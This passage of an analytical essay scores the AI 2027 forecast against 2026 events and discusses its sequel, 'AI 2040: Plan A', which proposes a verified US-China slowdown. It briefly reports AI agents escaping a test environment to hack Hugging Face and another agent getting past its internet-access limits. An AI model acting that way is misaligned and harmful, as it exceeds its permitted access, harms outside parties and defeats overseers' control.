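| The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | Not achieved |
| The leading company earns $35 billion over the year | 2026 | Revenue running ahead of the story, according to the team |
| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Not yet due when the team last scored the story |

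The predicted $35 billion is OpenBrain's total revenue for 2026. The team's grading post also gives a figure of $55 billion for OpenBrain's annualised revenue at the end of the year, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company whose annualised revenue grows steadily from $20 billion in January to $55 billion in December takes in about $35 billion over the year. Comparing a real company's annualised revenue with the $35 billion therefore makes the forecast look too cautious.

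Even so, the revenue forecast was probably too low. A member of the team wrote in the comments on Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than when the team did its grading. In the scenario, the leading company's run rate roughly triples during 2026, from $18 billion to $55 billion. In August the team estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, after allowing for a slowdown from the tenfold growth of earlier years.

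In the August update, the team called the "Coding Automation" chapter "very on-point" and the China chapter "more of a miss". It wrote that it wasn't expert on China but would probably have heard if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects. It still thought China had about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A comparison of test scores put Chinese models about four months behind, though the team suspected the true gap was larger.

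This miss matters more than the others for the charge that AI 2027 feeds a race, because an American official who trusted the scenario might have rushed to respond to a Chinese effort that hadn't begun. The date at least let readers notice the error, which a general warning about Chinese ambitions would not have done.

The protest is the easiest claim in the table to check, and perhaps the least informative. Whether 8,000 or 12,000 people march is weak evidence of how close AI is to automating research. The team's nearest equivalent, a survey measure of public worry about AI, was its largest numerical error. The team wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to be a much bigger public issue than a year earlier. That may be right, but the team chose the survey, and forecasters can always blame the measure after a miss.

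### November 2026

On 5 November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. It found that since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Employees using the most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

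Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. They based this on METR's central estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and on METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. By their calculation, the scenario doesn't reach that speed-up until five months later. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody slowed down on purpose; in the scenario, one appears in August 2027.

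The team's previous forecast was less than three months old. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. Because the team had published that probability, anyone could see how badly the model had done. The model was wrong about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and the same estimate had caused much of the delay in December 2025. The "postponement" reported by newspapers therefore rested largely on an estimate that the team abandoned within a year.

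Lifland's forecasts show how hard it is to learn from a single correction. In August he was glad that his 2025 forecast had put the superhuman coder later than his model did, because the later date then looked more accurate. He planned to set his date later than the model's again, but by a smaller margin. By November he had moved his date for a superhuman researcher, a more advanced milestone, from about 2030 to 2027.

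The "five months ahead" figure is less certain than it sounds. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The table below converts that range into the scenario's measure. It assumes that AI causes four fifths of the extra speed in every case and, as AI 2027 does, that algorithms account for half of ordinary progress.

| Anthropic's overall speed | Speed from AI alone | Equivalent multiplier for algorithms | When AI 2027 reaches it |
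|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| About 2 times | 1.7 | 2.4 | Around the turn of 2026 and 2027 |
| 3 times | 2.6 | 4.2 | March 2027 |

This simpler calculation puts the central case two or three months ahead of the scenario, while the team puts it five months ahead. At the low end of METR's range, actual progress is more than half a year behind the scenario.

The team supported its new date with six other calculations. Most gave a date in the second half of 2027, one gave mid-2028, and the full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The calculations are not fully independent, because several start from the same Anthropic data or from what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. The team warned that it had written quickly and might have made errors, but doubted that any would change the conclusion.

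Zvi, the blogger who had quoted Vance's remarks on AI, moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He thought forecasters who were surprised, and needed METR to confirm the speed-up, had been ignoring what the companies were telling them.

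### An outside marker

The most critical outside score came in the same month from Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared AI 2027 and similar forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. Naam found that the forecasts greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could finish. The gap widened between June and October 2026, as the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario implied.

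Naam blamed the tests more than the forecasters, whom he called honest and in many cases very accurate. Test-makers choose tasks that a machine can mark, and those are tidier than real work, so tests may overrate the models. His criticism is strong against any forecast that relies on METR's task lengths, but weaker against the November revision, which relied on how fast Anthropic's models were improving and on reports from the people building them. The revision could still be wrong, because employees may overrate a tool they use all day. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hadn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so he drew his conclusions mainly from OpenAI while the forecasters drew theirs mainly from Anthropic. Both may be right about the company they looked at. The dispute would shrink quickly if both companies published the same measure, such as how often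 the AI finishes a real research task without help.

Readers can see the errors in AI 2027 because the scenario gave dates and numbers and its authors kept publishing new ones. The missed benchmark, the broken graph, the Chinese project that didn't start and the 4 per cent are all documented, mostly in the team's own words. Hardly any of the scenario's critics have published a comparable record.

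The corrections reached people much less reliably. The footnote at launch went largely unread, and when the dates moved later, newspapers in several countries reported that the authors had cancelled a prophecy, though they had never made it with confidence. A White House adviser who dismissed the scenario as a false alarm in November 2025 would have had to follow a specialist blog to learn that its authors moved their dates earlier again in April 2026 and were expecting 2027 again by that November. The team's new message was also easy to misunderstand. Its November 2026 post gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AGI before 2028, depending on the author, but its full title includes the claim that the intelligence explosion looks like it "Will Happen in 2027 After All".

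## The 2026 sequel that recommends a slowdown

While the AI Futures Project was moving its dates back and forth, it spent most of its working time on a second large scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", published on 9 July 2026. This time the team explained the title at once. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote that "Plan A" stood for a recommendation. The year in the title is when superintelligence arrives in the story, instead of 2030, because the American and Chinese governments delay it.

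Thomas Larsen led the work, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dean, Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt wrote it with him. In 2025 the team had endorsed Greenblatt's defence of a fast takeoff. Alexander wrote some of the text but left his name off, partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely.

### A story that asks for something

The story starts much like AI 2027. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the new administration offers China a deal, and China accepts. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. Companies may then train models only in data centres where inspectors from both sides can watch, and they must publish their research. Customers' conversations with chatbots stay private.

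AI keeps improving under the deal, but more slowly. By 2035 it matches the best professionals in almost every field, and governments hold it at roughly that level while researchers work on alignment. Dozens of companies around the world catch up, because the methods are public. Even at this pace, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

In 2025 the authors insisted that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes its scenario as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors don't expect governments to adopt the plan, but they claim to predict what would happen if governments did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explained that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to cheat.

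Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had criticised drafts of Plan A, called it an optimistic forecast and complained that he couldn't tell which events the authors wanted and which they had included for realism. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that separates the two, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

The new form is also harder to score, because if 2029 passes without a deal, nobody will learn whether the authors were right about a deal's effects. The chapters before 2029 are easier to check. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that even if growth slows, AI companies could be spending more on data centres by 2028 than the American military budget, which is one reason the team expects AI to dominate that year's election.

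### Why 2040

The sequel's date is mostly a choice, whereas the one in AI 2027 was an estimate. Alexander gave three reasons for not delaying longer. First, arms agreements tend to fall apart. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons lapsed in 2026, after Russia and America had fallen out over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, a longer delay would give cheats more time. The team thinks inspectors could find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous model that needs a giant data centre today might one day need only a university's computers, which nobody could monitor.

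Ngo recommended removing all the dates, because people would fixate on 2040 and ignore the details. The blogger thezvi thought critics would then have mocked the authors for leaving the dates out. The title of AI 2027 had already led people to fixate on a year, and Kokotajlo said the authors now wanted scenarios with different default years to show their uncertainty. Larsen's median for superintelligence without a slowdown was 2030, and Kokotajlo expected it sooner.

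The team's revised forecast of November 2026 made the story's timing look worse, because a deal in 2029 would come too late to prevent the intelligence explosion. The team had written in July that they wanted something like the plan soon, because they didn't know how much time was left. But Alexander reported that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare, which leaves almost no slack even for a government that wanted to start immediately.

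### Testing a plan by writing it out

The authors think most AI policy proposals fail a test they call scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. If the story is hard to write, the proposal is probably less likely to work than it seemed, or has side effects that its supporters haven't admitted. The authors suspect that few people do this because it might embarrass them, and because testing a rival's plan takes a lot of work and wins few arguments. They decided to test their own plan first.

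An agreement to slow down gets more complicated in the years after it is signed. The chip factories keep running, so after a few years the world has ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Then a crisis breaks out over Taiwan, the inspectors go home, and each government assumes that the other has started racing. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times makes it ten times as fast, so speed grows with the square root of computing power. The table applies his guess to an invented case in which the last step, from fully automated AI research to superintelligence, would have taken a year when the deal began.

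| Computing power when the deal collapses, compared with its start | Speed of research | Time for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| The same | The same | 12 months |
| 10 times as much | About 3 times as fast | About 4 months |
| 100 times as much | 10 times as fast | About 5 weeks |

A deal that collapses late could therefore leave the world in more danger than it faced at the start. Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress the team had used for an early draft of AI 2027, calls this the "dry tinder" problem. The authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction", in which companies would build every new data centre with a kill switch that either the American or the Chinese government could use. If the deal broke down, either side could destroy the new machines, and the race would restart with roughly the computing power of 2029.

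In case somebody sabotages the switches, Kokotajlo offers what he calls a very dumb mechanism, in which America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. Each country could easily seize the other's centres, so the owners would wreck their machines rather than lose them.

Writing the story exposed a danger in the simple version of the plan, but the fix creates new difficulties. The blogger thezvi quoted a commenter, Kyle Corbitt, who couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if the attraction was that America could easily attack the sites. The blogger thought the economics might persuade voters. A commenter on Davidson's critique in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, asked whether the world should also slow chip production, which would tackle the build-up at its source.

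How well a plan does in a scenario depends on who writes it. The team also wrote short scenarios for rival plans in which America doesn't make a deal, and negotiations fail in each. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they fail because America won't let China verify American compliance. A supporter of one of those plans might write a version in which America allows it. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) asked for competing scenarios of this kind, arguing that abstract plans are hard to judge because nobody has worked through their trade-offs in even one possible world.

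Kokotajlo wants to go further and have opponents attack each plan in war games. His example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. As he tells it, the officer playing the Americans in a Japanese war game hid his fleet to the north and destroyed the Japanese one. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know about the attack. The Americans did know, and they did much the same thing in the real battle.

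Almost nothing important happens in AI 2040 until the deal with China, and within a month Kokotajlo regretted this. He now thought America would be more likely to get a deal once a good version of the rules was already working at home. He hadn't seen this clearly enough during a year of writing to change the plot, and he called it the most important point in the feedback.

### Does it answer the charge of feeding the race?

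The sequel gives officials an option that AI 2027 lacked. In the story, the 2028 candidates argue over a flowchart of five plans.

| Plan | What America does | What it does about China |
|---|---|---|
| D, the default | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can | Tries to get there first |
| C, "burn the lead" | Slows down by a few months | Stays just ahead |
| B, "fight China" | Slows down a little more | Holds China back, by strict export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
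| A | Slows down for about a decade | Agrees a deal that both sides can check |
| S, "shut it down" | Stops | Agrees a deal to stop |

The flowchart sets out a government's choices at a turning point, as Jessica Dai had wanted AI 2027 to do, but it covers only one turning point and omits earlier ones, such as the theft of the model weights.

The authors also argue against racing more directly than before. They write that whoever wins won't have much of a lead and won't choose to slow down to make the technology safer. Kokotajlo tested this informally by asking an audience of about a hundred people how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were about three months and about a third of it, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026). That leaves about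 one month for safety work, whereas the hopeful ending of AI 2027 needed two or three. A show of hands at a talk is a crude survey, but some 40 per cent of the audience came from leading AI companies.

Ngo still thought the team was unintentionally reinforcing the story of a race with China. He would have preferred them to reject the premise, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that "maybe he's right about that". He defended the framing by saying that policymakers in Washington already think in terms of a race, and his team wanted to start from that view and show them a way out. Larsen gave a similar reason, and thezvi, who has always disliked talk of a race, agreed that most readers would dismiss a scenario that didn't include one. Another commenter made the opposite complaint, that the team didn't take American hostility to China seriously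 enough.

This is a reasonable way to talk to people who already believe in the race. It does less for officials who haven't thought much about AI, and who would learn from the scenario that the subject is mainly about China. Tóth Csaba, a reader commenting below the announcement, thought that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that the plot needs them to have adopted the AI safety community's view by 2028. If he's right, the authors are partly teaching Washington a framing that they say it already had.

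The flowchart carries its own risk because it includes sabotage and military strikes as an option, Plan B. The authors argue against it, but a hawkish adviser could adopt Plan B and ignore the case for Plan A.

Their attitude to self-fulfilling prophecy has also changed. In a footnote to AI 2027, they denied attempting one. In AI 2040, they say they want to advocate something good and add, "If enough people do likewise, it can happen." They now hope that a published story will help bring about what it describes, which makes it harder to argue that AI 2027 was too minor to encourage a race. However, a race that companies and governments already wanted would have needed less encouragement than a treaty.

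Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and he wants ideas such as Plan A to be in the public debate by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian report that draws on the Washington Post. Governments do sometimes adopt whatever proposal is available in a crisis, and thezvi gave the example of how quickly lockdowns and cash payments became possible during the Covid pandemic. But a frightened president would be choosing among all five plans, and it isn't obvious that fear of China's AI would lead him to the one that shares American research with China.

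Kokotajlo gave different accounts of how much he was trying to persuade anyone. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. When the columnist for Semafor's *View* suggested that an optimistic message might sell better than fear, he answered that the goal was careful analysis. He said his team would probably annoy a lot of people through clumsy framing, and he hoped more skilful people would make the work compelling. The columnist found the plan more hopeful than AI 2027 but thought it read a bit like a fairy tale, in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

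### Would either government sign?

Alexander gave two reasons why China might agree: its leaders would share some of America's fears about AI moving too fast, and because they are behind, they would gain from an enforced tie. That gain is the main difficulty in Washington. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argued that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections would show whether each side was keeping the deal but wouldn't make its terms acceptable. One participant in the debate thought China would accept equality with America but never a deal that locked in its inferiority. Thezvi replied that if so, even a wise and cooperative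 American government might have nothing to offer that both sides could accept, unless they were desperate.

Kokotajlo answers that America would also be protecting itself. He told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons pose little danger to the country that owns them, but a superintelligence might turn on its makers or help a president become a dictator. A country that expects to lose control of its own AI gives up little by sharing the lead. This answer can persuade only people who already accept the danger, and most of the critics don't. The writer Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start.

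Friedman also objected to how the authors treat China's present views. By his account, they suggest in their FAQ that the Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate the importance of superintelligence and will change its mind once the stakes become clear. He called this an "awakening" theory that takes the place of an account of national interests. In AI 2027, a similar awakening leads the General Secretary to join the race, though the team had found no sign of such a conversion by August. In the sequel, it leads China to a treaty. China's leaders might well understand the arguments and still prefer to concentrate on practical uses of AI.

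Past talks between the American and Chinese governments give the doubters some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign policy think tank, recalled that the 2024 Geneva meeting produced no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted America to lift its export controls. But China is interested in cooperation of its own design. According to Semafor, China's top diplomat said in June 2026 that the country was speeding up the creation of a global organisation for AI cooperation.

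Kokotajlo prefers the wartime alliance between America and the Soviet Union to any arms treaty as a precedent. The two countries had been close to enemies, and the Soviets kept spying on the American atomic bomb project, but their staffs were in constant contact about who would do what. They had a common enemy who was already attacking, and for a similar deal, AI would have to frighten both governments as much. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten added that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and wondered which right-wing president could make this deal.

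The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thought the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent even if it happened. Thezvi considered this normal for a hard problem, since any story that ends well has to include some unlikely events. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that the plan would work as written, but thought trying it might produce evidence that would persuade leaders to shut everything down instead.

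Naam, who later compared the team's forecasts with company data, had a different objection to the plan. He accepted that the authors had tried to prevent abuses of power, but he called their controls on computing "a recipe for authoritarianism" and thought the threat was made up. Vitalik Buterin saw that the two sides were arguing from incompatible forecasts, and he didn't know which was right. He would side with the critics if AI is a normal technology, but would be closer to the plan if superintelligence is due in 2030.

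Buterin suggested that both sides agree now on a list of triggers, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent, and consider a slowdown if enough of them happen by a certain time. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the triggers never to happen. This would be a better use of AI 2027's dated predictions than arguing over who was right, because the outcome would commit people to considering a slowdown. Thezvi liked the idea in theory but asked who would make and honour such an agreement, since people had often rushed past what they once called red lines.

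### What companies and governments did next

A few days after AI 2040 came out, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later in July, about a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. By Kokotajlo's account, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. He told Lawfare that he found this very encouraging, because until recently the companies had basically been saying they would follow Plan D. He didn't claim that his team had prompted the petition.

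Frazier noted in the same interview that, after the hack, Kokotajlo had also raised the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut the chance of Plan D from 30 to 20. Most of what Plan D lost must have gone to plans other than Plan A, some of which also involve a race. Combining the 18 per cent with his estimate of the remaining danger gives about a 15 per cent chance that Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe.

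In September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Like Plan A, these promises would let outsiders see inside the companies, but they would cover only participating companies, none of which is Chinese.

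OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after an agent got past the limits on its internet access, the company announced a wider pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI made both decisions alone and no rival was bound to follow, so the pauses are closer to a company using up its lead than to a verified slowdown. The timing of these moves doesn't show that Plan A influenced them, and the hacking incidents gave the companies an obvious reason to act without it.

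The American government didn't adopt the idea of a slowdown. Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press and CBS News reported, and vowed never to stifle AI. In the same week, though, after his summit with Xi Jinping, Washington announced regular talks with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. The two governments could end up discussing different things again, as they did in Geneva. The Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement, according to Pakistan's Express Tribune, referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
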